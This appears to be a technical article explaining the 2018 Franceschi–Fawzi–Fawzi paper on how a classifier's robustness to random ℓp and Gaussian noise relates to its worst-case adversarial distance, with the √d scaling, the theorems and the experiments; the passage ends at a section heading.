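# Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise: the 2018 paper by Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi

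## The question, the definitions and the earlier results

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that neural networks that label ordinary pictures well will mislabel them after an alteration too small for a person to notice, if someone searches for the most damaging one. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random alterations do much less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and brightness from 0 to 1, chosen distortions averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced two small networks to 0% accuracy on their training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same networks, and a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 4 to 5% of images. At a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits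 hardly readable, the networks still labelled about half the images correctly.

A decade of attempts has not removed neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, find that adversarial examples become easier to build as image resolution rises, but leave the underlying cause open.

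In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi asked whether one can predict how much random noise a classifier will withstand on a given picture from the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. They found that one can if the classifier is close to linear near that picture. The prediction is the size of that perturbation multiplied by a known factor, typically about the square root of the number of pixel values. Jean-Yves Franceschi and Omar Fawzi worked at the École Normale Supérieure de Lyon, and Alhussein Fawzi did the work at the UCLA Vision Lab before moving to DeepMind. They published the paper at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, in April 2018.

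### Terms and definitions

An input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks that classify ImageNet photographs, has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. A classifier f computes a score for each of L possible labels and returns the label with the highest score, written g(x). The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier switches from one label to another. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with two labels, the score is f(x) = wᵀx + b for a fixed weight vector w and number b. The sign of the score decides the label, and the boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to w.

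The size of a perturbation depends on how one measures it. The ℓp norm of a vector r, for p from 1 to infinity, is

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + … + |r_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

For p = 2, the ℓp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. For p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and for p = ∞, it is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. The ℓp ball, the set of vectors whose norm is at most 1, is a round ball for p = 2, a cube for p = ∞, and a diamond-like body with its corners on the axes for p = 1. Rotating the axes preserves Euclidean length but changes every other ℓp norm, so any result for p ≠ 2 depends on using pixel values as the coordinates.

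The worst-case distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label, or equivalently the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The paper's equation (2) defines the perturbation itself:

r∗ₚ(x) = argmin over r of ‖r‖ₚ, subject to g(x + r) ≠ g(x),

and the worst-case distance is its norm, ‖r∗ₚ(x)‖ₚ. For a linear classifier there is an exact formula, |f(x)| / ‖w‖ₚ′, where p′ is the dual exponent, the number that satisfies 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The dual of 2 is 2, and 1 and ∞ are each other's duals. The case p = ∞ shows why the dual turns up. An adversary who may change every pixel value by at most some small amount will push each one in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, so the effects of all the weights add up, and the sum of absolute weights is ‖w‖₁.

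Random noise needs a probability in its definition, because some draws of the noise will change the label and others won't. Equation (1) fixes a distribution ν for the noise vector v and a flip probability ε, and asks how far one must scale the noise up before the label changes with at least that probability:

r_ν,ε(x) = min |α|, subject to P[ g(x + αv) ≠ g(x) ] ≥ ε.

Random-noise robustness is the smallest noise scale at which the label changes with probability at least ε. It is infinite if no scale reaches that probability. This happens for a linear classifier with two labels when the noise is symmetric about zero and ε is one half or more, because half of all draws push the input away from the boundary. The theorems bound the robustness ratio, which is random-noise robustness divided by worst-case distance.

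Franceschi and colleagues consider two families of noise. In the first, v is drawn uniformly from the ℓp ball. At p = 1 the draws are sparse, with most of the change on relatively few pixels, like the salt-and-pepper specks from a faulty sensor. At p = ∞ every pixel value changes by an independent uniform amount, which is the usual model for the rounding error when a device stores brightness in a limited number of levels. The second family is Gaussian noise with mean zero and any covariance matrix Σ whose trace is 1. The trace condition sets the average squared Euclidean length of v to 1 but does not determine how the noise is spread over the pixels. White noise, with Σ equal to the identity matrix divided by d, is spread evenly. Other choices of Σ can concentrate the noise on part of the picture or make it depend on the picture's content.

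### Why the factor is about √d

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at Euclidean distance r from the picture. If n is the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary, moving the picture by a length t in a unit direction v brings it closer to the boundary by t(v·n), where v·n is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The label changes once this amount exceeds r. An adversary picks v = n and needs a length of r. If v is random, its d squared components add up to 1 and no direction is special, so its squared component along n averages 1/d. That component is therefore usually around 1/√d in size, and the move needs a length of around √d · r.

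At d = 150,528, √d is about 388. A typical random direction then makes an angle of about 89.85 degrees with n, so nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to n and has no effect.

The flip probability ε changes only the constant in front of √d. In high dimension, v·n is very nearly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. So for a flat boundary and ε = 1%, the noise must have length √d · r / 2.33, or about 0.43 √d · r.

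A related calculation in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) explains why the worst-case distance is so small. For a linear classifier with a random weight vector, changing the sign of the score takes a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its dimension. The paper's theorem extends this to random convolutional networks of constant depth, with some limits on width. Random noise has to be about √d times longer than the worst-case perturbation to flip the linear classifier, which makes it roughly as long as the input itself. At ImageNet resolution, the adversary's perturbation is hundreds of times shorter than that.

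### The linear result of 2015

The first theorem of this kind came from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, which the journal *Machine Learning* published in its 2018 volume. They drew noise uniformly from the surface of a Euclidean sphere, and compared the two kinds of robustness after averaging each over the data. For any linear classifier with two labels and any ε below 1/12, the average random-noise robustness lies between C₁√d and C₂√d times the average worst-case distance, where

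C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε).

At ε = 1%, these are about 0.31 and 1.07, and the bell-curve estimate of 0.43 falls between them. The theorem places no condition on the weights, so it holds for every linear classifier, regardless of how it was trained.

An artificial example in the paper shows the effect of dimension. Each picture is square and contains one vertical or horizontal line, and pictures with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness classifies every picture correctly while ignoring the line. Fawzi and colleagues shrank the brightness offset as the pictures grew, so that the worst-case distance stayed at 0.1. The random-noise robustness kept rising, and at d = 2,500 it was at least 15 times the worst-case distance.

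They also measured both quantities on real data, using a linear support vector machine that separates handwritten 4s from 5s. With every image scaled to length 1, the average worst-case distance was 0.08 and the average random-noise robustness, at ε = 1%, was 0.97. The ratio is about 12, which matches 0.43√d for d = 784. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so on average the classifier tolerated random noise larger than that distance. Support vector machines with polynomial boundaries of degree 2 and 3, which the theorem does not cover, had ratios of about 11 and 10, which suggested that the result did not require the boundary to be flat everywhere.

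### The 2016 analysis of nonlinear classifiers

The NeurIPS paper *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries and to semi-random noise, which lies between random and worst-case noise. In the semi-random setting, an adversary searches for the smallest label-changing perturbation in the subspace S spanned by m random directions. When m = d, S is the whole input space and the adversary finds the worst-case perturbation. When m = 1, S is a single random line, and the adversary chooses only which way to move along it and how far.

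For linear classifiers, the semi-random distance is about √(d/m) times the worst-case distance. The proof follows the reasoning about a single random direction, with m directions in place of one. For a flat boundary, the ratio of the worst-case distance to the semi-random distance equals the length of the boundary's unit normal after projection onto S. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto its first m coordinates, and the squared length that survives is close to m/d. In full, the theorem reads

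√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r∗‖₂ ≤ ‖r_S‖₂ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r∗‖₂,

where r_S is the adversary's best perturbation inside S. The inequality holds with probability above 1 − 2(L+1)δ, for a tolerance δ that one is free to set. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ and not on d. For δ = 0.05 and m of 250 or more, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3.

At m = 1 the bounds are much further apart. With δ = 0.05, they run from 0.31 to 33 times √d · ‖r∗‖₂. The wide range is real, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away. Fixing a flip probability, as the 2015 and 2018 papers do, keeps a few such lines from distorting the result, since only the fraction ε of draws that cross the boundary soonest matters.

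Under the √(d/m) law, an adversary confined to a random subspace with m = 0.01d dimensions needs a perturbation only √100 = 10 times the worst-case distance, which may still be imperceptible. At ImageNet resolution, such a subspace has about 1,500 of the 150,528 dimensions, and the factor is 10 compared with 388 for m = 1. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that a classifier with a small worst-case distance is also vulnerable to noise that is overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial.

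For a curved boundary the theorem needs a limit on the curvature. Fawzi and colleagues defined curvature by fitting balls: at each point of the boundary between two labels, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one label's region, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary, inverted, is the curvature κ. A plane has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The condition is

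κ ≤ (0.2 / (ζ₂ ‖r∗‖₂)) · (m/d),

with ‖r∗‖₂ here the distance to the boundary in question. Under it the semi-random distance stays between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m) · ‖r∗‖₂, again with a probability that depends on δ and the number of labels. The condition applies separately to the boundary between the current label and each rival, and it leaves out rivals that are too far off to matter. That spares it the corners where three labels meet, since the curvature there can be infinite even for a linear classifier.

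The factor m/d comes from the geometry of the decision boundary. Semi-random noise moves the input a distance of about √(d/m) · ‖r∗‖₂, almost all of it parallel to the boundary's tangent plane. Over a distance s in that direction, a surface of curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κs²/2, which here is κ(d/m)‖r∗‖₂²/2. The boundary can be treated as flat only if this is small compared with ‖r∗‖₂, so κ‖r∗‖₂ has to be small compared with m/d.

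The condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5ζ₂(d/m) times the worst-case distance, so the boundary must be flatter as m gets smaller, and flattest for purely random noise (m = 1). For m = 0.01d, the radius must be roughly 500 times the distance. For m = 1 at ImageNet resolution, it must be more than 750,000 times the distance even if ζ₂ is set to 1, and ζ₂ is above 1,000 when m = 1 and δ = 0.05.

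### What the 2016 experiments tested

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) law on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, using MNIST and the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, and on the larger VGG-F and VGG-19, using ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace and estimated the semi-random and worst-case distances with a method close to DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the approximate boundary. They then divided the ratio of the semi-random distance to the worst-case distance by √(d/m), which gives 1 if the prediction is perfect.

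| Subspace size, m/d | LeNet on MNIST | LeNet on CIFAR-10 | VGG-F on ImageNet | VGG-19 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

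The averages are close to 1, including the 1.04 ± 0.08 of VGG-19 at m/d = 1/100. The spread from image to image depends on the number of dimensions in the subspace, as the theory predicts. A hundredth of MNIST's 784 dimensions is only about 8, while a hundredth of ImageNet's is about 1,500. The smallest ratio in the table is 1/100. For purely random noise (m = 1), the paper gives no measured average, only an example with a single photograph of a cauliflower, which VGG-F classifies as an artichoke once the noise is plainly visible.

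The evidence on curvature has a similar limit. Because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary near randomly chosen images. Each slice contained the worst-case direction and one random direction, and the boundary looked nearly flat except at the corners where labels meet. When they used the curvature of the plotted VGG-F curves in their condition, the condition held for m of about 0.001d, or some 150 dimensions at ImageNet resolution. They acknowledged that the curvature of a slice is not the κ of the theorem. They did not report that the condition held for m = 1, where it is about 150 times stricter, and ζ₂ makes it stricter still. In 2016, the √d law for random noise on deep networks therefore rested on measurements from larger subspaces and on a proof whose condition nobody had checked for m = 1.

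Another demonstration fell outside the theorem's setting. The subspace consisted of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", randomly shifted and resized, with d/m about 228. A combination of the words, too faint to see in the resulting image, made the network label a potflower as a pineapple. The authors acknowledged that these directions were far from uniformly random, but the result suggested that the law might still hold when the noise has some structure.

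The 2016 theorem could not settle how the amount and kind of structure in noise affect robustness, because it measures every perturbation by its Euclidean length and treats all directions as equally likely. Salt-and-pepper specks and rounding error have a different natural measure of size and favour some directions over others. Gaussian noise that falls mainly on the bright parts of a picture is also uneven across directions. Franceschi and colleagues aimed to cover these cases. They replaced the limit on curvature with a requirement that the boundary be locally approximately flat, meaning that near the input it fits between two parallel planes.

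## What the paper proves for linear and nearly flat classifiers

Franceschi and colleagues work out the linear case in full and then extend it to curved boundaries.

### Uniform noise on a linear classifier

Take a linear classifier with two labels, f(x) = wᵀx + b. Adding noise αv to the input changes the score by α·wᵀv, so the label flips when this change is opposite in sign to f(x) and at least as large. The ℓp ball is symmetric, which makes v and −v equally likely. The flip probability is therefore

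P(flip) = P( wᵀv ≥ |f(x)|/α ) = ½ · P( |wᵀv| ≥ |f(x)|/α ).

The only unknown is how large wᵀv, the projection of the noise on the weights, tends to be. The answer comes from a result by Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005) in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓ_p^n-ball*. They show that one can draw uniformly from the ball by taking d independent random numbers gᵢ with density proportional to exp(−|t|ᵖ), summing the |gᵢ|ᵖ and one further exponential random number, and dividing every gᵢ by the p-th root of the total. The total is about d/p, so the division shrinks each coordinate by a factor of order d^(1/p).

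The coordinates of v are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the standard deviation of wᵀv is ‖w‖₂ times that of a single coordinate. In high dimension, it is approximately ‖w‖₂ / d^(1/p) times a constant, which is √2 for p = 1, 1 for p = 2 and 1/√3 for p = ∞.

Noise starts to flip labels when α times this spread is comparable to |f(x)|, which means α of order |f(x)|·d^(1/p) / ‖w‖₂. The worst-case distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖ₚ′. Dividing one by the other cancels |f(x)| and leaves the factor in Theorem 1:

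ζ₁(ε) · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖ₚ′/‖w‖₂ ≤ r_p,ε(x) / ‖r∗ₚ(x)‖ₚ ≤ ζ₂(ε) · d^(1/p) · ‖w‖ₚ′/‖w‖₂.

The factor depends on the weights and p but not on the input. For p = 2, it is √d for any weights, as Fawzi and colleagues had proved in 2015.

### Where the constants come from

The lower bound uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity exceeds a given multiple of its mean. Applying it to (wᵀv)² shows that the flip probability is at most a multiple of α². The flip probability therefore stays below ε when the noise is below a certain scale, which gives ζ₁(ε) = C√ε.

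The upper bound requires large projections to happen often enough, which follows from the Paley–Zygmund inequality. Under this inequality, a non-negative random quantity X exceeds t times its mean, for t between 0 and 1, with probability at least (1 − t)²·E[X]²/E[X²]. With X = (wᵀv)², the denominator is the fourth moment of the projection, which Barthe and colleagues also bound. This gives ζ₂(ε) = 1/√(c − √(c′ε)), valid for ε below c²/c′.

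Franceschi and colleagues give no numbers for C, c and c′, which must work for every p, d and w at once. This requirement narrows the range of ε that the result covers. The variances above alone force the upper limit, c²/c′, below 0.1%, whereas the paper's experiments with uniform noise use ε = 1.5%. The gap is harmless, because the same argument covers every ε below 1/12 when it uses the exact second and fourth moments for a given p.

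The √ε factor in the lower bound is also smaller than it needs to be. For p = 2 and ε = 1%, Markov's inequality with the exact variance gives 0.14√d, while the true value is about 0.43√d. An appendix gives a better constant, proportional to 1/√ln(3/ε), which shrinks far more slowly as ε falls. This constant holds only for p ≥ 2, although the appendix states it for every p > 1. If p = 1.5 and the classifier uses a single pixel value, the noise on that value has tails like exp(−|t|^1.5), which are heavier than a normal distribution's. The robustness ratio then falls as 1/(ln(1/ε))^(2/3) for small ε, so it eventually drops below any fixed positive multiple of 1/√ln(3/ε). The error occurs where the proof bounds a power series, and it does not affect Theorem 1, which uses √ε.

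### Equal weights and a single weight

Two extreme classifiers with d = 10,000 show how much the weights matter. One gives every pixel value the same weight, and the other gives all its weight to a single pixel value. The table compares the factor in Theorem 1 with the actual robustness ratio at ε = 1%, calculated from the distribution of wᵀv.

| Noise | Equal weights: factor | Equal weights: ratio at ε = 1% | Single weight: factor | Single weight: ratio at ε = 1% |
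|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 100 | 30 | 10,000 | about 2,600 |
| p = 2 | 100 | 43 | 100 | 43 |
| p = ∞ | 100 | 74 | 1 | 1.02 |

When only one weight is nonzero and p = ∞, random noise is almost as harmful as an adversary. Each pixel value changes independently by any amount up to the noise scale, so the one value that matters often changes by nearly the full amount. At p = 1, random noise is much less harmful than an adversary. An adversary puts the whole change into the value that matters, while random noise spreads the same total change over all 10,000 values, so that value receives only about a ten-thousandth of it.

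Most classifiers lie between these extremes. The factor ranges from d^(1/p) to √d when p is above 2, and from √d to d^(1/p) when p is below 2. So √d is the best case against dense noise, such as rounding error, and the worst case against sparse noise.

Proposition 1 gives the typical value. If the direction of w is uniformly random, then as d grows the factor divided by √d tends to

√2 · ( Γ((2p − 1)/(2p − 2)) / √π )^(1 − 1/p)

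for every p above 1, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. This limit is 1.17 at p = 1.5, exactly 1 at p = 2 and 0.80 at p = ∞. At p = 1 the factor grows slightly faster than √d, as √(2d ln d), because it involves the largest single weight, and the largest of d independent normal numbers is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations. At ImageNet resolution √(2d ln d) is about 1,890, against 388 for √d.

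When p is not 2, the usual summary of the paper, that the factor is about √d, therefore depends on an assumption about the weights. Training does not produce random weights, and Franceschi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition is asymptotic and applies only to random hyperplanes. Measurements are needed to determine whether it describes a trained classifier.

### Gaussian noise

If v is Gaussian with covariance Σ, its projection wᵀv is exactly normal, with standard deviation ‖√Σ w‖₂, where √Σ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Theorem 2 bounds the robustness ratio for every ε below 1/3:

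ζ₁′(ε) · ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂ ≤ r_Σ,ε(x) / ‖r∗₂(x)‖₂ ≤ ζ₂′(ε) · ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂,

with ζ₁′(ε) = 1/√(2 ln(1/ε)) and ζ₂′(ε) = 1/√(1 − √(3ε)).

Bounds are not strictly necessary here. Write Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) for the normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε. The label flips with probability exactly ε when α‖√Σ w‖₂·Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) = |f(x)|, and so for every ε below one half

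r_Σ,ε(x) / ‖r∗₂(x)‖₂ = ( ‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂ ) / Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the white-noise version of this formula.

At ε = 15%, the value in the paper's experiment with Gaussian noise, the quantile is 1.036, so the exact constant is 0.97. The constants in Theorem 2 are 0.51 and 1.74, so each of its bounds on the ratio is within a factor of about two of the exact value. At ε = 1%, the exact constant is 0.43, and the theorem's constants are 0.33 and 1.10. Franceschi and colleagues lose a factor of one half in deriving ζ₂′, but the exact formula shows that the constant they print is correct.

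Since Σ has trace 1, the total variance of the noise is 1, and q = ‖√Σ w‖₂²/‖w‖₂² is the share of it that lies along w. The factor equals 1/√q. For white noise, q = 1/d, so the factor is √d. If 1% of the variance lies along w, the factor is 10 in any dimension.

In the extreme case where all the noise lies along w, the factor is 1 and the classifier is no more robust to noise than to an adversary. The robustness ratio at ε = 1% is 0.43, less than 1, because α measures the root-mean-square length of the noise and individual Gaussian draws can be more than twice as long. Noise perpendicular to w never flips the label, however large it is.

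Proposition 2 gives conditions under which √d is typical for Gaussian noise. If w points in a uniformly random direction, the square of the factor is close to d with high probability for any covariance Σ with small Tr(Σ²). Tr(Σ²) measures how concentrated the noise is. For noise spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, it equals 1/k. The probability bound contains the term 2·exp(−1/(200·Tr(Σ²))), which exceeds 1 unless k is above about 140, so the proposition guarantees nothing for noise confined to a handful of pixels. It also assumes that w is unrelated to Σ. Noise that follows the content of a picture can easily break that assumption, because a trained classifier's weights also reflect what pictures contain.

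### Boundaries that are only nearly flat

The locally approximately flat (LAF) condition has two parameters: γ says how flat the boundary must be, and η says how far from the input the flatness must extend. Let x∗ be the boundary point closest to x in the ℓp norm, and take the plane tangent to the boundary at x∗. Shift one copy of this plane towards x, by a fraction γ of the way from x∗ to x, and another copy the same amount in the opposite direction. The classifier is (γ, η)-LAF at x if, within the ℓp ball of radius η around x,

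- every point on x's side of the nearer plane has the same label as x, and
- every point beyond the farther plane has a different label.

The boundary may have any shape between the planes. If γ = 0, it is exactly flat inside the ball, and if η = ∞ as well, the classifier is linear.

Theorem 3 follows almost immediately. Noise that stays short of the nearer plane cannot change the label, and noise that passes the farther plane must change it. The classifier's random-noise robustness therefore lies between those of two linear classifiers, whose worst-case distances are 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the true one. Applying Theorem 1 to each gives

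(1 − γ)·ζ₁(ε)·F ≤ r_p,ε(x) / ‖r∗ₚ(x)‖ₚ ≤ (1 + γ)·ζ₂(ε)·F, where F = d^(1/p) · ‖∇f(x∗)‖ₚ′ / ‖∇f(x∗)‖₂.

The gradient ∇f(x∗) replaces w because it is perpendicular to the boundary at x∗, as w is for a linear classifier. With γ = 0.1, the bounds widen by 10%. The theorem holds if η is at least (1 + γ)·ζ₂(ε)·F·‖r∗ₚ(x)‖ₚ, which is the largest noise radius the upper bound allows.

The two bounds use different parts of the LAF condition. If the boundary curves away from x, points on x's side of the nearer plane still have x's label, so the lower bound holds, but the noise required may be much larger than the upper bound. If the boundary curves around x, the upper bound holds but the lower bound can fail.

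Theorem 4 does the same for Gaussian noise. Gaussian draws have no maximum length, so a few land outside the ball where the flatness condition applies. The proof sets aside some of the flip probability to cover these draws, so ζ₁′(ε/2) replaces ζ₁′(ε), ζ₂′(3ε/2) replaces ζ₂′(ε), and ε must be below 1/6. At ε = 15%, the first constant falls from 0.51 to 0.44 and the second rises from 1.74 to 2.37, before multiplying by the factors 1 ± γ.

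The radius also needs a small margin, which the paper prints as 8·Tr(Σ²)·ln(4/ε), but the underlying inequality gives the square root of that expression. For white noise at ImageNet resolution and ε = 1%, the correction raises the margin from 0.03% to about 2% of the radius, which is still too small to matter.

### How LAF compares with the 2016 curvature condition

LAF is easier to satisfy than the 2016 assumptions of Fawzi and colleagues, who required a smooth boundary and limited its curvature everywhere, even far from the input. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. No ball inside the narrower side of a crease can touch it, which makes the 2016 curvature infinite there. LAF allows a crease that stays between the two planes. The formal definition in the 2018 paper mentions a smooth boundary, but a footnote removes this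 requirement by letting any plane through x∗ replace the tangent plane, with its normal vector in place of the gradient. LAF also restricts the boundary only inside the ball of radius η.

The flatness condition is still strict because it must hold over a large ball. For p = 2, the ball's radius is about √d times the worst-case distance. With γ = 0.1, the boundary can deviate from its tangent plane by at most a tenth of the worst-case distance anywhere in that ball.

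If the boundary is shaped like a large sphere, LAF requires its radius to be at least 5d times the worst-case distance, by the same estimate of bending used for the 2016 condition. The 2016 condition requires the same radius for purely random noise if its constant ζ₂ is set to 1. The actual value of ζ₂ is far larger, but LAF avoids it by fixing a flip probability instead of covering nearly every random line. LAF also drops the 2016 condition's smoothness assumption, though on a smoothly curved boundary it still requires a radius of curvature proportional to d.

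Most real networks would not satisfy LAF if it were read strictly. A single patch of another label anywhere on x's side of the nearer plane violates it, and a ball hundreds of times wider than the worst-case distance could easily contain one. Franceschi and colleagues therefore add that their results still hold if the two conditions are true only with high probability.

The paper does not include this version, but the argument is short. If a noise draw lands on an exception with probability at most δ at the relevant scales, the flip probability shifts by at most δ. The lower bound then holds with ε − δ in place of ε, and the upper bound with ε + δ. Exceptions must therefore be rarer than flips, so at ε = 1.5%, fewer than 1.5% of draws can land on one. The assumption is now about random draws, which an experiment can sample, rather than every point in the ball. The paper's evidence that deep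 networks satisfy this assumption comes from two-dimensional slices of their boundaries and from how well the bounds predict measured robustness.

### Many labels, and what the theorems leave out

With L labels, noise can cross any of L − 1 boundaries. Theorem 5 extends Theorem 1 to this case for linear classifiers, with the difference between two labels' weight vectors in place of w. The upper bound keeps its constant, since noise that crosses the nearest boundary has already changed the label. In the lower bound, ε/(L − 1) replaces ε, because the proof gives each of the other labels an equal share of the flip probability. The upper bound uses the label with the nearest boundary, while the lower bound uses the label with the smallest ratio of norms, which may be a different one. At p = 2 this makes no difference, because the ratio of norms is always 1.

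For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, dividing ε by 999 reduces the lower bound by a factor of about 32 if ζ₁ is proportional to √ε. With the logarithmic constant, which is valid for p of 2 or more, the factor at ε = 1.5% is only about 1.5. Even this smaller factor assumes the worst case, in which every rival label is as close as the nearest and no draw of the noise would cross two boundaries at once. Franceschi and colleagues report that the two-label constant still gave a valid lower bound in their experiments. They say, without giving the proofs, that the Gaussian and LAF theorems extend to many labels by the same substitution.

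The paper extends the 2016 theorem to more kinds of noise, but it treats only random noise, and none of its theorems covers an adversary who searches a random subspace of dimension m above 1. Theorem 2 allows Gaussian noise confined to such a subspace, but that is a different case. If Σ spreads the noise evenly over m randomly chosen directions, the subspace contains about m/d of the squared length of w, and each direction gets 1/m of the noise variance. The share of the noise along w is therefore about 1/d, and the factor is still √d. An adversary free to choose within the same subspace needs only √(d/m) times the worst-case distance, but that result comes from the 2016 theorem and requires its curvature condition.

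## What the experiments measured

Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on one linear classifier and one deep network. They measured robustness to random noise with an exhaustive search over noise scales. They also plotted slices of a second deep network's boundary as evidence that the boundary is nearly flat.

### A linear classifier on handwritten digits

The first experiment used a linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. It labelled 84% of the test images correctly. The worst-case distance needs no estimating here, because the exact formula for linear classifiers applies. For each of a range of values of p, Franceschi and colleagues measured random-noise robustness at ε = 1.5% on 1,000 test images and compared it with their equation (4):

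estimate = ζ₀ · √d · ( Γ((2p − 1)/(2p − 2)) / √π )^(1 − 1/p) · ‖r∗ₚ(x)‖ₚ.

The estimate is the worst-case distance times Proposition 1's typical factor for random weights, with the proposition's √2 absorbed into the constant ζ₀. The theory does not give a value for ζ₀, so Franceschi and colleagues fitted it to the measurements and got about 0.72. The experiment could therefore test only whether a single constant works for every p, not whether the overall level of the estimate is right. They judged that a single constant does work, and called the estimate "remarkably accurate".

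The measurements also lay between the upper and lower bounds of Theorem 1. Without numbers for the constants in those bounds, a reader cannot tell how demanding that test was.

### Whether one constant fits every p

One can check equation (4) without any data, because the robustness ratio of a linear classifier with random weights is easy to calculate directly. The calculation is not in the paper. In high dimension the projection wᵀv is very nearly normal, with standard deviation σₚ‖w‖₂/d^(1/p), where

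σₚ = p^(1/p) · √( Γ(3/p) / Γ(1/p) ).

A normal variable has a 1.5% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 2.17 standard deviations, so the robustness ratio is the factor of Theorem 1 divided by 2.17σₚ.

| p | Ratio by direct calculation | Ratio by equation (4) | Error of equation (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.48√d | 0.59√d | +24% |
| 2 | 0.46√d | 0.51√d | +10% |
| 5 | 0.50√d | 0.43√d | −13% |
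| 10 | 0.54√d | 0.42√d | −22% |
| ∞ | 0.64√d | 0.41√d | −36% |

Equation (4) leaves out σₚ. Theorem 1 determines the ratio only up to constants, and the right constant depends on p. For random weights, ζ₀ would have to rise from 0.65 at p = 2 to 1.13 at p = ∞, and 0.72 is correct only near p = 2.7. Above p = 2, the true ratio rises with p, but the equation's estimate falls.

The estimate could be better or worse for trained weights, which are not random. At p = 2 the ratio does not depend on the weights, so the 10% error also applies to the MNIST classifier. At p = ∞ the ratio depends on how evenly the weights are spread. Equation (4) would be exact there if ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ were 0.51√d instead of the 0.80√d of random weights. This would happen if about 60% of the weights were zero and the rest were normally distributed, which is plausible for MNIST because its images have blank margins, but the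 paper does not report this figure.

A 36% error would be hard to see in the paper's plot, because the vertical axis is logarithmic and runs from 0.1 to 1,000, so the error shifts a curve by only about 5% of the height. The curves also fall steeply because the same noise has a far larger ℓ₁ norm than ℓ∞ norm, an effect unrelated to ζ₀. For a linear classifier with well-spread weights, random-noise robustness falls by a factor of d/√6 between p = 1 and p = ∞, which is about 320 on MNIST. The estimate follows most of that fall automatically, because it contains the measured worst-case distance in the same norm.

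### VGG-19 on ImageNet

The second experiment is a better test of the √d law because Franceschi and colleagues kept ζ₀ = 0.72 from the digits and fitted nothing new. They applied equation (4) to VGG-19, again with ε at 1.5%, and used 200 ImageNet validation images for each p. The number of labels rose from 2 to 1,000, and √d from 28 to 388. They found that the estimate again predicted the measured robustness accurately, and that the measurements lay within the bounds of Theorem 3, the version for nearly flat boundaries.

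This time the vertical axis covers eight powers of ten. If the required noise had not grown with √d, the estimate would have been off by a factor of 14, which would be visible even on that scale, whereas an error of a factor of 1.5 would be hard to see. The experiment therefore supports the growth with √d much more strongly than the value of the constant or its dependence on p.

The paper doesn't report how much robustness varies from picture to picture, but the variation is probably large. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports worst-case distances for VGG-19 that average about a thousandth of the length of the image vector, with the smallest around a ten-millionth. By equation (4) at p = 2, the average picture would tolerate random noise about a fifth as long as its image vector, which is plainly visible. The picture with the smallest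 distance would change label under noise far too faint to see.

### The error in the worst-case distance

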